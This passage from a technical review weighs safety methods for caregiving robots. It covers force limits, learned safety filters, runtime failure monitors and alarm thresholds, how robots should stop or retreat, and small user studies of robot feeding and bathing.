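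|---|---|---|---|
| 1 N/mm | 24 N | 0.05 J | 33 cm/s |
| 10 N/mm | 77 N | 0.005 J | 10 cm/s |

The filter's energy limit would allow a force of more than 50 N on the stiffer tissue. The limit also does not prevent clamping, because an arm moving forward at 1 mm per second has almost no kinetic energy, but its motors can keep pressing harder.

The forces in the real trials were much lower than these calculations allow. Twelve healthy people each held out five kinds of object in two positions, repeating each combination three times, for a total of 360 handovers. The force on the palm stayed below 10 N in every trial and below 7 N in 95% of them. Most peaks were under 3 N. The screw and a cylinder produced the highest forces, and a cube the lowest.

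The filter was on in all 360 trials, so it is unclear how much of the gentleness came from the filter and how much from the policy. Participants were also told to be cautious, and some adjusted their hands to help the robot. A hand in the air can give way when pushed, unlike a head against a headrest. With only 12 participants, the results are compatible with the robot exceeding 10 N on up to about 22% of similar people, at the 95% confidence level.

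Inaccuracy would also be a problem near the face. In 30 separate reaching tests, only half of the movements ended within 1 cm of the target, and the average vertical error was about 4 cm. Mulkana and colleagues attribute this partly to the filter, which suppresses small corrections near the target. A person can move their palm under a gripper that is 4 cm off, but a care recipient may be unable to move their mouth to it.

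### Predicting force while dressing someone

Of these methods, robot-assisted dressing comes closest to the sustained contact in care, because the garment drags on the person's arm for much of the task. In *Force-Constrained Visual Policy*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024) treat the force on the person as a constraint when choosing how the dressing robot moves. Mulkana and colleagues, who consider this the work closest to theirs, say the method uses a model to predict force and keeps the predicted force within set limits.

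Suppose a sleeve has caught on the elbow. Pulling straight ahead would raise the force to 14 N, and pulling slightly upwards would raise it to only 7 N. With a 10 N limit, a robot that can predict both forces chooses the upward movement before the force exceeds the limit. An emergency stop triggered by a force threshold would act only after the straight pull had exceeded the limit, and the sleeve would still be stuck.

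A learned prediction also removes the need to specify a stiffness for every combination of fabric and body, but an inaccurate prediction would cause the same kind of error as a wrong stiffness.

Mulkana and colleagues object that such a model does not transfer well to precise, direct contact, because a dressing robot acts on the person through cloth. This seems right for feeding. Cloth stretches, so the force can build up over several centimetres, whereas a hard spoon on a gum can exceed a force limit within a millimetre or two. The objection is weaker for bathing, where a soft cloth or sponge lies between the robot and the skin, but a model trained on sleeves would still need new recordings because wiping involves different pressures and friction.

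### Learning which states lead to failure

Barrier functions require an equation that defines what counts as unsafe. That equation is easy to write for a distance or a force, but not for food about to slide off a spoon. Learned filters use examples of success and failure instead.

Kim and colleagues distinguish between formal guarantees, statistical support and empirical results. A barrier condition offers a formal guarantee if its assumptions hold. The two learned filters described below have only empirical support, from tests on robots handling objects and, for one filter, also from a simulated car avoiding an obstacle. In the published tests, neither filter was used near a person's mouth or skin.

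In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) describe a filter called LatentSafe. It relies on a world model, a network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers, the latent state, and predicts the latent state that will follow a movement. A classifier gives each state a score ℓ, which is negative if the failure is already visible, for example if sweets have fallen out of their bag.

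A further network estimates whether the robot can still avoid failure:

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(s′) }

Here s′ is the state that the world model predicts after movement a. V is negative if the failure has happened or if every available movement leads to it. Suppose a robot is lifting an open bag of sweets and none have spilled yet, so ℓ is 0.4. If the best available movement leads to a state with V = 0.2, then V is 0.2 now and the robot can still prevent a spill. If the best movement leads to a state with V = −0.1, then V is −0.1 now and a spill is unavoidable.

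Before each movement, the filter checks V for the state that the policy's chosen action would lead to. If V is above a small positive threshold, the robot takes that action. Otherwise, a second policy that was trained to keep V as high as possible takes over.

In a simulated test, the robot had to pick up a green block from between two red ones. It could touch, push and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over. In one run, V turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, while the classifier detected a failure only at step 28, after they had fallen. Over 50 runs, a block fell 20% of the time with the filter, compared with 36% without it. This kind of rule suits care better than a distance limit because it allows contact and forbids a particular outcome.

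Nakamura and colleagues then tested the filter on a real arm that picked up an open bag of Skittles. They trained the world model on 1,300 recordings, including 150 in which the bag spilled. One of their policies had learned from demonstrations with a sealed bag, so it often lifted the bag by the wrong end. This policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and 4 of 15 with it. In three of those four runs, only one sweet fell out. A better policy spilled one sweet in 15 runs without the filter and one in 15 with it, so the filter did not hinder it.

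The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag. These bags are stiffer, and Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the world model could not predict how they would move. A filter could fail in a similar way for a care recipient whose arm is much stiffer than those in the training data, even if the camera image looks familiar.

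LatentSafe would also be difficult to use for care because its inputs are camera images and the robot's own position, and a spoon that presses on a gum with 2 N looks much the same as one that presses with 20 N. The world model also has to learn from some examples of failure. Researchers can get these by spilling 150 bags of sweets, but they can't injure people to get them, so the examples for care would have to come from a simulator or an instrumented mannequin. Nakamura and colleagues say that their implementation carries no formal assurance, because errors in the world model, the classifier and V can combine.

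### The lowest future score in TAIL-Safe

Ahmed and Begum's TAIL-Safe instead evaluates what one particular policy is likely to do if nobody intervenes. If a spoon is 20 cm from a cheek and heading for it, LatentSafe's V could be positive because the robot still has time to turn, but TAIL-Safe's score should be negative if this policy usually carries on from there and hits the cheek.

Each combination of state s and movement a first gets an immediate score h between −1 and 1. It combines three measures: whether the camera can see the object, whether the view resembles the training data, and whether the gripper is well placed to grasp. TAIL-Safe then calculates

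Q(sₜ, aₜ) = min( h(sₜ, aₜ), γ · Q(sₜ₊₁, π(sₜ₊₁)) )

where π is the policy and γ is 0.99. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards, so a good start can make up for a bad end. Here, Q can't be higher than the lowest discounted score still to come, and one failure makes it negative.

During training, the software works backwards from the end of each attempt, which counts as +1 for success and −1 for failure. The scores below are invented examples for two attempts that look the same until the last moment.

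| Step | Immediate score h | Q if the attempt succeeds | Q if the attempt fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.29 | −0.97 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.30 | −0.98 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.30 | −0.99 |
| Outcome | | +1 | −1 |

In the failed attempt, Q is negative from the first step even though every immediate score is positive. A network trained on many attempts can use small differences between the attempts to estimate Q before the outcome occurs.

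Ahmed and Begum collected the failures in a digital twin, a computer copy of the scene that they built from 100 photographs in about 20 minutes. They ran the policy there about 500 times per task, moving and turning the objects and adding noise to the policy's movements. About 40% of the runs failed.

During a real task, the robot carries out the policy's movement if Q is zero or higher. If Q is negative, the filter adjusts the movement in the direction that raises Q fastest, in up to ten small steps.

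The real-robot tests used two tasks, with 50 attempts per condition.

| Task | Success without TAIL-Safe | Success with TAIL-Safe | Corrections per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking one sweet from a cluttered table | 25% | 100% | 0.80 |
| Placing an object in a bowl | 20% | 100% | 0.85 |

The improvement is far too large to be due to chance, although the 25% figure cannot be exact for 50 attempts. Fifty successes in 50 attempts are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%, which for a feeding robot would mean nearly two failed bites in a 30-bite meal.

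A method that detects unsafe states well may still be poor at correcting them. In a comparison with other methods, a learned barrier function separated safe from unsafe states with an AUROC of 0.987, but only 6.9% of its corrections worked. Its score was almost the same across the unsafe states, so it gave little indication of which way to move. Ahmed and Begum judged the corrections with a version of their own Q, which probably favours TAIL-Safe, but a flat score would be a problem under any measure.

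They also tested disagreement among five copies of the policy, each trained from a different random starting point. Its AUROC was 0.525, barely better than guessing, because the copies tended to agree on the same wrong movement. Tytarenko's five networks predicted the next state rather than the next movement, so the result does not apply directly to that monitor, but it does show that agreement among networks does not prove that a movement is safe.

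TAIL-Safe's assurance holds only under conditions like those in the digital twin. Objects must be within 5 cm and 30° of their original positions, and the lighting must not hide them from the camera. Q becomes unreliable beyond the tested positions. The policy must also be deterministic, always responding to the same input with the same movement. Many diffusion policies start from random noise, so they would need a fixed noise pattern or an extended version of the filter.

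The digital twin reproduces how a scene looks and how the robot moves, but not friction or contact forces. It predicted success for 8% of the grasps that failed in reality, and Ahmed and Begum warn that it may overestimate success on tasks with a lot of contact. The paper also gives conflicting figures for how early the filter detects a failure, which matters because a real arm needs time to react. The main text gives 410 milliseconds, but the appendix gives 23 milliseconds, which is less than half the time between two of the robot's movements.

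To adapt TAIL-Safe to feeding, a developer would have to replace the grasping score with measures of how the spoon lines up with the mouth and how hard it presses. Ahmed and Begum designed the immediate score so that others can make such changes. The training runs would also need to cover much larger movements, because a person can easily turn their head more than 30° to answer a friend.

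## What an alarm can prevent

An alarm can prevent an injury only if the robot has time to respond and the people around it have not switched the alarm off. Simple calculations show that both conditions are hard to meet.

### The time available

Suppose a spoon moving at 5 cm/s presses into a cheek that acts like a spring with an illustrative stiffness of 1,000 N/m. The force rises by 50 N each second and reaches 10 N after 0.2 seconds.

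Several delays use up this time. In *Towards Human-Robot Collaboration with Parallel Robots* (2023), a robot took 9 to 58 milliseconds to detect contact. Xu and colleagues' monitor took about 40 milliseconds per step to calculate its score. If the monitor runs only as often as an Assistive Gym policy, up to 100 milliseconds can pass before the next check. An arm that brakes at 2 m/s² then takes another 25 milliseconds to stop.

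When the arm stops, the force is F = k(vt + v²/2a), where k is the stiffness, v the speed, t the delay before braking and a the deceleration. If sensing takes 50 milliseconds, computing 40 and waiting 100, the spoon advances 9.5 mm before the arm brakes and another 0.6 mm during braking. The force reaches 10.1 N, so the alarm comes slightly too late.

The table uses the same delays. A compliant arm acts as a second spring behind the spoon, so the combined stiffness k is given by 1/k = 1/k_tissue + 1/k_arm.

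| Speed | Tissue | Arm | Time to reach 10 N | Force after stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm/s | 1 N/mm | rigid | 0.1 s | 21.5 N |
| 5 cm/s | 1 N/mm | rigid | 0.2 s | 10.1 N |
| 2.5 cm/s | 1 N/mm | rigid | 0.4 s | 4.9 N |
| 5 cm/s | 10 N/mm | rigid | 0.02 s | 101 N |
| 5 cm/s | 1 N/mm | 0.1 N/mm | 2.2 s | 0.9 N |
| 5 cm/s | 10 N/mm | 0.1 N/mm | 2.0 s | 1.0 N |

Slowing the arm leaves more time to react, but making it compliant leaves even more. Compliance also makes the result almost independent of the tissue's stiffness, which is useful because nobody knows exactly how stiff a particular gum is. However, a compliant arm is less accurate, and at a stiffness of 0.1 N/mm, a push of only 1 N moves the spoon 1 cm off course.

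The last two rows are optimistic because they leave out the arm's momentum. Even if its motors cut out at first touch, an arm with an effective mass of 3 kg moving at 5 cm/s would press with up to 2.7 N on the softer tissue and 8.7 N on the stiffer one, and an alarm triggered by contact cannot remove all of that force.

Experiments confirm that a quick reaction does not guarantee a small force. In *Safe Collision and Clamping Reaction for Parallel Robots During Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023), Mohammad, Schappler and colleagues used a robot whose legs all carry one light platform. It ended every contact within 130 milliseconds, but at about 0.4 m/s the force reached 70 N. In *SafePR* (2025), Mohammad, Habich and colleagues tested the approach at up to 1.5 m/s. The robot detected and ended all 72 contacts within 25 to 275 milliseconds, with forces below the ISO/TS 15066 limits. Those limits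 are for workers, and a caregiving arm with heavier moving parts would probably react less well.

The calculation also assumes that the first touch triggers the alarm. This is reasonable for a spoon on a cheek but not for one in the mouth, where contact is normal. If the alarm triggers only when the force reaches 5 N, the force rises to about 15 N during the same delays.

An alarm before contact leaves far more time to react than one after it. A spoon moving at 5 cm/s takes two seconds to reach a cheek 10 cm away, but after contact the force reaches 10 N in only 0.2 seconds. However, monitors are less accurate early in an episode, so earlier alarms usually mean more false alarms.

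### How many alarms are justified

For simulated feeding, Tytarenko reported a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 21% halfway through an episode. If a robot delivered 1,000 spoonfuls and 10 were bad, a monitor with those rates would catch 9 or 10 of the bad ones. It would also stop about 208 of the 990 good ones, so only about 4% of its alarms would be justified.

The table repeats the calculation with Tytarenko's false positive rates at other points in the episode.

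| Time into the episode | False positive rate | Good spoonfuls stopped | Share of alarms justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 64% | 634 | 1.5% |
| 10 s | 21% | 208 | 4% |
| 15 s | 6% | 59 | 14% |
| 20 s | 0.1% | 1 | 91% |

At the lowest false positive rate, nearly every alarm is worth attention, but the alarms come after the episode is over and may partly reflect how long failed episodes last. The false positive rate would have to be just under 1% for half of the alarms to be justified.

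The share of justified alarms also depends on how often spoonfuls go wrong, and 1% is only an assumption. If one spoonful in 1,000 goes wrong, the share falls to about 0.5% with a 21% false-alarm rate and 49% with a 0.1% rate. A safer robot therefore needs a more accurate monitor, because fewer of the alarms come from real failures.

At 30 spoonfuls a meal and three meals a day, 1,000 spoonfuls last about 11 days. The monitor with the 21% rate would sound roughly 20 alarms a day. A caregiver who assumed that every alarm was false would be right about 96% of the time, and checking usually means walking across the room while the food gets colder. The caregiver might understandably stop checking or turn down the sensitivity. They would then treat the rare real alarm the same way, because it sounds like all the others.

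This can make a less sensitive monitor safer in practice. A caregiver who responds to half the alarms from the monitor above deals with about five of the 10 bad spoonfuls. A hypothetical monitor that catches only 60% of bad spoonfuls but has a false positive rate of 1% would sound about 16 alarms in 11 days. A caregiver who responds to all of them deals with six of the bad spoonfuls.

How disruptive a false alarm is also depends on how the robot responds. If it pauses for two seconds, 208 needless pauses add seven minutes over 11 days. If it calls a caregiver each time, the same error rate is probably intolerable. *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) separates detection from response. Its robots register every contact but use the estimated force to determine whether to stop, so a light touch need not interrupt the task.

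Requiring two signs of trouble can also reduce false alarms. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) combines a score for unfamiliar camera images with a score for how uncertain the policy is about its next movements, and tests the combination on five tasks, such as stacking blocks and folding a rope. When both scores had to exceed their limits, the monitor caught 72% of failures and flagged 16% of successes. A version that needed only one high score caught 93% of failures and flagged 57% of successes, though it raised its alarms earlier, less than half as far into the task.

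Of the 1,000 spoonfuls, the stricter version would catch about seven bad ones and stop 158 good ones. The looser version would catch about nine and stop 564. Römer and colleagues suggest using the looser version, which accepts either sign, when failures could directly endanger people. For a feeding robot, that would be reasonable only if each alarm caused a very mild response, because the alarms would interrupt more than half of the good spoonfuls.

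### Setting a threshold with conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets an alarm threshold with a stated limit on false alarms. It requires no examples of failure and no assumption about the shape of the score distribution.

To use it, a developer records good spoonfuls and keeps the highest monitor score from each. With 99 spoonfuls and a permitted false alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is the 95th score in ascending order. If the next good spoonful comes from the same conditions, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top five places, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%. In general, the threshold is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, in that order, where n is the number of recordings and α is the permitted rate.

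Because the method uses the highest score from each recording, the 5% applies to the whole spoonful rather than to each check. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses almost the same method and sets the threshold so that about 90% of the recordings stay below it.

Low error rates require many recordings. A 1% rate requires recordings of at least 99 good spoonfuls, or a little over three meals, and a 0.1% rate requires 999, or about 33 meals. The robot would have to feed the person during those meals without a properly set monitor.

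The stated rate is also an average over all the sets of recordings a developer might have collected. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022) found that many thresholds calculated from individual sets missed their target. With 19 recordings and a 5% target, the actual false alarm rate has a 14% chance of exceeding 10%. With 99 recordings, the chance falls to about 2.5%.

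The guarantee, like the alarm limits of Xu and colleagues, does not cover missed failures. A monitor that produced random numbers could meet the 5% limit on false alarms while catching only about 5% of bad spoonfuls.

The guarantee weakens when the person changes. Suppose the highest scores for good spoonfuls follow a bell curve and the threshold gives 5% false alarms. If a worsening tremor raises those scores by one standard deviation, the false alarm rate rises to 26%. A change that lowers the scores would reduce false alarms but could hide real failures. The person may also eat more slowly when tired. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) keeps its threshold constant during a task because unfamiliar conditions can change how fast the task progresses.

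A change in the policy has a similar effect. After a software update, the robot may approach the mouth along a different path, so the old scores no longer describe its normal behaviour. The developer would have to collect new recordings after every update that affects movement. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) also names worn hardware and drifting sensors as causes, so the threshold can become wrong even if nobody deliberately changes anything.

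Römer and colleagues set their thresholds for false alarm rates between 1% and 10%, but the stricter version described above flagged 16% of successful runs. This is probably because their tests deliberately included unfamiliar conditions, such as blocks of a different size, which the guarantee does not cover.

*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tried to prepare a monitor for changed conditions by adding runs with clutter, unfamiliar objects and reworded instructions to the data used to train it and set its threshold. For feeding, the equivalent might be recordings with a slouching person, a different spoon or evening light.

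In tests of one policy on a real robot, the changes raised the monitor's F1 score from 0.41 to 0.54, averaged over many thresholds. A rule that always predicted failure would have scored 0.73. With a second policy, the score rose from 0.75 to 0.81, and the same rule would have scored 0.77. The extra recordings improved the monitor, but a developer can't assume that they restore the stated error rate for a new person.

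### Freezing

A robot freezes by holding every joint where it was when the alarm sounded. Freezing is often sensible while the spoon is still in the air, because the food stays level and the person can see that the robot has stopped.

Freezing the arm is wrong when the spoon is in the mouth of someone having a spasm, because the spoon needs to move with the head. A frozen arm can also keep pressing. If it stops while pushing on the gum with 9 N and a caregiver takes ten seconds to arrive, the person endures that force for ten seconds. Backing away at 5 cm/s would end the contact in about 0.2 seconds for the softer tissue in the table.

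### Going limp

The robot can go limp by using its motors only to support its own weight, so that a person can push it aside. Engineers call this zero-gravity mode. It is a better response than freezing when the person being fed has a spasm with the spoon in their mouth.

Mohammad and colleagues compared two ways a robot can react to a collision, going limp and retreating. The robot lost contact 34 milliseconds after it began to go limp, compared with 74 milliseconds after it began to retreat. But going limp did not release an object clamped between the robot's links. The researchers think small forces left in the motors were enough to keep the object trapped. A care recipient whose arm is pinned against a mattress might also stay trapped, especially if they are too weak to push the robot away.

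If the robot is holding up a person's arm, it should lower the arm slowly or hold it still until someone can take it. If the robot goes limp instead, its motors support only its own weight, and the person's arm can drop onto a bed rail.

### Retreating

Retreating moves the tool away from the person, and it ended contact fastest in the clamping tests. The robot estimates the direction of the contact force and moves 5 cm in that direction. This works well for a platform that has bumped into someone's side.

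Inside the mouth, the same rule of retreating 5 cm in the direction of the force could cause an injury. If the lower teeth push up on the spoon, the robot would drive it into the palate. A feeding robot should instead withdraw the spoon along the path by which it entered. If a bite reflex has clamped the teeth on the spoon, however, withdrawing it would pull on the teeth, and the robot would do better to go limp until the jaw relaxes.

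Mohammad and colleagues gave their robot a fallback in case its first reaction was wrong. It began to retreat when the estimated force reached 10 N, and went limp if the force rose to 40 N, on the assumption that the retreat was making things worse. Both values are too high for a mouth, but a caregiving robot should likewise try something else if the force keeps rising after it responds.

All of these choices require the robot to identify the kind of contact. Mohammad and colleagues measured an accuracy of about 80% for a neural network that distinguished clamping from collision. If a caregiving robot chose wrongly that often, one response in five could be the harmful one. It may be safer to base the choice mainly on information the robot already has, such as whether the spoon has passed the lips or whether the gripper is supporting an arm.

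### Handing over to a human

*Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning* (Liu, Dass and colleagues, 2023) describes a monitor that signals for human help. At each step, it predicts 200 possible futures, each ten steps long, and checks whether the predicted states are unlike the demonstrations or resemble moments just before a person previously took control. It signals for help when it has flagged five of the last ten states.

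With this approach, no one has to be injured to provide examples of failure. Each time a caregiver took over from a feeding robot, the seconds before the takeover would become an example of something going wrong. But the caregiver would have to watch constantly at first, as the supervisors did during the first round of these experiments.

The researchers compared their monitor with an earlier method that made the same number of requests for help. By the third round, the robot and its supervisor packed coffee pods successfully in 93% of attempts, compared with 58% for the earlier method, and assembled gears in 83%, compared with 70%. The periods that the monitor and a human observer marked as failures overlapped by only 21 to 32%, depending on the task, although this was better than the alternatives.

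Handing control to a caregiver is the wrong response when harm is less than a second away. At ten checks a second, five flagged states take at least 0.4 seconds to accumulate, by which time the force in the first example would be 20 N. The caregiver then has to notice the request, look at the robot and take control. *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning* acknowledges that its tasks involved mistakes that were fairly easy to recover from, and that only one person supervised each task. Mistakes such as dropping a coffee pod leave time for someone to help, unlike a spoon in the throat.

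A caregiver may be out of the room, since one reason a person might want a robot is to eat without someone beside them. Handing over to the caregiver is therefore more useful as a second step, after the robot has reached a position where waiting is safe.

### Starting again after a stop

If a feeding robot stops safely but can't resume, the person doesn't get the rest of their meal. Rizwan's *Enhancing robot autonomy* divides safety responses into four kinds by how the robot recovers. The feeding examples below are illustrations.

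| Response | What the robot does | Feeding example |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | Changes its behaviour and continues | Slows down when the head moves |
| Self-recovering | Takes steps to get back to the task | Backs away and finds the mouth again |
| Temporary | Waits until the hazard has gone | Holds the spoon away during a cough |
| Terminal | Stays stopped | Parks the arm after a force sensor fails |

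Resuming too easily is dangerous as well. In *Sub-Millisecond Reflexes for Continuous Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), the robot waits after a safety reaction until someone pushes it with more than 10 N, which starts its recovery without any computer command. This suits a worker standing beside the arm, but someone with paralysis may be unable to push that hard, and a spasm could restart the robot by accident while the spasm is still going on. A caregiving robot needs a restart signal that its user can give deliberately and is unlikely to give by mistake. A feeding robot should also locate the mouth again before it moves.

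## Studies with users and records from everyday use

When robots have fed or washed real people, their safety has depended mostly on force limits, a stop button and a researcher watching from nearby, and rarely on a learned monitor. The studies are small, and most of the evidence from people with disabilities concerns feeding.

### Feeding outside the laboratory

In *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues had six people with motor impairments use a robot arm to feed themselves a meal in a university cafeteria, office or conference room. Five had a spinal cord injury in the neck, and one had arthrogryposis, which stiffens the joints from birth. The arm, mounted on a wheelchair or a hospital table, brought each forkful close to the mouth and stopped where the person could reach it.

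This robot stops the fork outside the mouth, so any touch during the approach is a mistake and the force limit can be stricter than for a robot that enters the mouth. The arm stops at 1 N while approaching the face and at 4 N in most other movements. It allows about 50 N only when pushing the fork into food. A separate program checks 60 times a second that the force sensor and stop button are connected and that nobody has pressed the button. If no all-clear signal arrives for half a second, the arm stops. At 5 cm/s the arm would travel 2.5 cm in that time, so this check protects better against a disconnected sensor than against a fork that is already touching someone.

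| User's condition | Bites eaten | Problems the user fixed | Times a researcher stepped in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal injury, C3 | 15 | 8 | 1 |
| Spinal injury, C5 | 24 | 2 | 10 |
| Arthrogryposis | 31 | 7 | 7 |
| Spinal injury, C3 | 30 | 22 | 3 |
| Spinal injury, C5–6 | 23 | 5 | 1 |
| Spinal injury, C2 | 14 | 3 | 2 |

Researchers stepped in 24 times over 137 bites, about once every six bites. They moved the plate, straightened the fork in the gripper or restarted software. The paper reports that the first user resolved 16% of the problems and the second 88%, but the counts give 89% for the first and 17% for the second, so the two figures are probably swapped in the text.

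The fork stopped where the person could eat in 94% of the first user's attempts and in all of the other users' attempts. This measure does not include force. The main text describes no injuries, but even zero injuries in 137 bites would not establish safety. The injury rate could still be as high as about 2% (at the 95% confidence level), or about two injuries a day for someone who eats 90 bites a day.

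One of the six, Jonathan Ko, then used the robot at home for ten meals over five days. In six of those meals, the robot delivered at least 80% of the bites without Ko taking over. The University of Washington's *assistive feeding robot gets tested outside the lab* (2025) dates both studies to 2024.

Face detection caused the most worrying problem. Reflections on Ko's forehead led the software to detect faces that weren't there, until a caregiver put a cap on him. In some lighting he did not want the robot to approach by itself, so he steered it. He adjusted the arm's resting position so that turning a single joint brought the fork straight to his mouth, which reduced the steering to one button press. But the fork approached at eye level whatever settings he tried. An occupational therapist judged that the robot had raised his independence at meals from "dependent" to "supervision", which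 still requires a caregiver on standby.

In January 2025, Jenamani and colleagues tested FEAST in two people's homes, over three meals each. One user has multiple sclerosis and leans forward to eat. The other has a spinal injury and needs the food placed inside the mouth.

FEAST's software defines a zone where the user's head can be. If it detects a face outside that zone, such as that of a caregiver behind the chair, the robot moves to a safe state instead of delivering the food. The fork's holder has a weak point that breaks under excessive force, leaving only the fork tip in the mouth. The break stops the robot from pushing further, but a user who can't use their hands may need help removing the tip. The user and the experimenter each had an emergency stop.

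Users can also change FEAST's behaviour in ordinary language. A language model translates the request into new settings, and the software rejects values outside preset ranges. Users can add only three kinds of step: pausing, waiting for a gesture and retracting. Jenamani and colleagues say these limits guarantee safety, but the guarantee depends on how well they chose the ranges.

Both users finished their meals with few interventions by researchers. An occupational therapist who had not seen FEAST before also tried personalising it. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) describes this as validating the system's safety, which is too strong. One therapist's session can show that the controls make sense to a professional, but not how often the robot would hurt someone.

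### Bathing one forearm

Madan and colleagues tested RABBIT, their robot for washing, rinsing and drying skin, on the forearms of 12 people lying on a hospital bed. Eleven had no mobility limitations and were 24 years old on average. The twelfth was 45 and had lived with multiple sclerosis for 26 years. Each person had three trials of each task and one of the full sequence, making 120 trials in all.

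Before the trials, the researchers lifted each participant's wrist and let it drop, so that people without disabilities could practise keeping their arm limp. They also asked whether the robot's usual force was uncomfortable and adjusted it if so. The washing tool has a sponge on a plate held by four soft springs, so it can tilt to follow the arm. The robot dries the arm by patting instead of rubbing, as caregivers do for people whose skin blisters or tears easily.

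Participants gave the full wash an average of 4.83 out of 5 for comfort, with a standard deviation of 0.58. Since the 12 ratings were whole numbers, 11 people must have given the top score and one a neutral 3. The person with multiple sclerosis lay with their forearm turned palm down, a position the researchers had not prepared for, but the robot still completed all three tasks. This person's main discomfort came from soap and water left under the arm.

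The robot estimates the person's pose once, at the start, and plans its strokes from a picture taken before it touches the skin. Madan and colleagues acknowledge that it would need to react during a stroke to cope with tremor. A force controller and the springs can absorb some movement, but the planned path doesn't follow the arm when it moves. The study reports how the force felt to participants, but not how many newtons the robot applied.

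Earlier work on bathing covers narrower questions. According to Madan and colleagues, the 2010 bed-bath robot of King and colleagues had a compliant arm designed for safety but depended heavily on human guidance, and it cleared debris without using soap or drying the skin. They also describe a six-electrode capacitive sensor from 2019, which measures how a nearby body changes an electric field and so can follow the contour of a limb without pressing on it. This could help when a limb moves under a towel or out of a camera's view. But Madan and colleagues object to using the sensor alone because tracking position does not control force.

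Previous bathing research largely left out people with mobility limitations. RABBIT adds a test with one such person, on one forearm, which is very little evidence for a task that covers the whole body.

### Scratching and shaving with Henry Evans

Henry Evans, who later tested a feeding monitor at home, was also the main user in early work on scratching. ECN Magazine's *‘Robots for Humanity’ Helps Quadriplegic Perform Daily Tasks* (2011) reports that, ten years after his stroke, he used a PR2 robot in a laboratory to scratch himself and shave his cheek. Engineers stood by to intervene. The project's 2013 article, *Robots for Humanity*, describes software that combines the abilities of the user and the robot.

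This safety arrangement differs from a policy that scratches by itself, because Evans both chose the movements and monitored the contact. He controlled the robot through a web page, which, according to Georgia Tech, he could use from California to move a robot in Atlanta. When he scratched his own face, he could feel where the tool was and steer it accordingly. Someone with no feeling around the itch, or with slower control, would be less able to choose the movements or monitor the contact.

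Evans later had a PR2 at home for seven days. The World Economic Forum's *How 'robot eyes' can help people with motor impairments* reports that he found uses the researchers had not anticipated, such as holding a washcloth in one robot arm and a brush in the other. That inventiveness is good for independence, but a monitor trained only on the researchers' planned tasks would have had to assess unfamiliar movements within a week.

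These accounts describe what Evans achieved but give no contact forces or failure rates for scratching. They show that a person with quadriplegia can use a robot to scratch themselves, but not how safely. More recent scratching tests, including those by Wang and colleagues, had more participants and included counts of hits and misses, but their participants could move their arms.

### Buttons, voices and gestures

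The person being helped can notice things no sensor on the robot measures, such as a sore gum or food that is too hot. The robot can use that knowledge only if the person has a way to signal at the moment of danger. *The Wouse*, a paper on one device for sending that signal, reviews how older robots handled this.

An occupational therapist placed the stop button for MASTER, a desktop robot, wherever the user could still move, such as at a foot, elbow or chin. Another desktop robot, DeVAR, stopped when the user said "stop", when it detected a loud noise, or when it met an obstruction with a force of more than about 2 kg (roughly 20 N). It also had a panic switch near the cheek. Designers of these robots relied heavily on keeping most of the user's body out of the arm's reach, which a robot that washes people can't do.

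Caregiving can also block the user's signals to the robot. The robot's arm can block a head tracker's view of the head or the user's view of the screen. In Nanavati and colleagues' study, two users controlled the robot by voice or with a mouth-operated joystick, neither of which they could use while chewing. Their bites took longest, at 2 minutes 26 seconds and 1 minute 41 seconds, compared with 1 minute to 1 minute 15 seconds for the others. However, the slowest user also had an earlier, slower version of the robot. A separate stop button stayed within reach, but a user who can reliably move only their mouth may have no second way to press one.

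Mouth gestures cause a different kind of false alarm. FEAST's user with a spinal injury did not want opening his mouth to signal "ready", because talking would trigger it. He recorded himself holding his mouth open for longer, and the software generated a detector for that gesture from a few examples. Users can test such a gesture while the robot holds no utensil before relying on it.

*WAFFLE* (2025) removes the need for a deliberate signal. Wearable sensors detect chewing, and the robot waits until it subsides before bringing the next bite. Fifteen people without impairments compared this with two simpler rules, and the table shows how many found the timing appropriate.

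| Setting | Fixed interval | Open mouth | Wearable sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating alone | 8 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Eating with others | 13 of 15 | 11 of 15 | 13 of 15 |

Two people with motor impairments also found the wearable version's timing appropriate when they ate alone. When people ate with others, the sensors did no better than a timer. Waiting for someone to finish chewing should reduce the risk of choking, but the study measured opinions about timing rather than how often people choked.

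In *Control Without Control*, Gupta, Puthuveetil and colleagues (2026) use the term "implicit control" for ways a user can modify an autonomous robot's behaviour while it keeps working. Such signals are attractive for safety because they take no extra effort from someone who is busy eating, but they are also easier to trigger by accident.

### The Wouse, a detector of winces

People wince when something starts to hurt, and many people with quadriplegia can still wince on purpose. *The Wouse* (Grice, Lee and colleagues, 2012) describes a stop switch for the PR2 robot that is triggered by a wince. Evans, who can wince, helped design it.

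The device is a pair of safety goggles with an optical mouse sensor fixed inside the left temple. Shutting the eyes tightly pulls the skin at the temple forward, and the sensor measures this as it would measure a mouse moving across a desk. The software discards very small movements and calculates five numbers for each of the rest: the movement's size and direction, and the count, total size and average direction of all movements in the past 250 milliseconds. If a support vector machine then classifies the movement as a wince, the system cuts power to the robot's motors.

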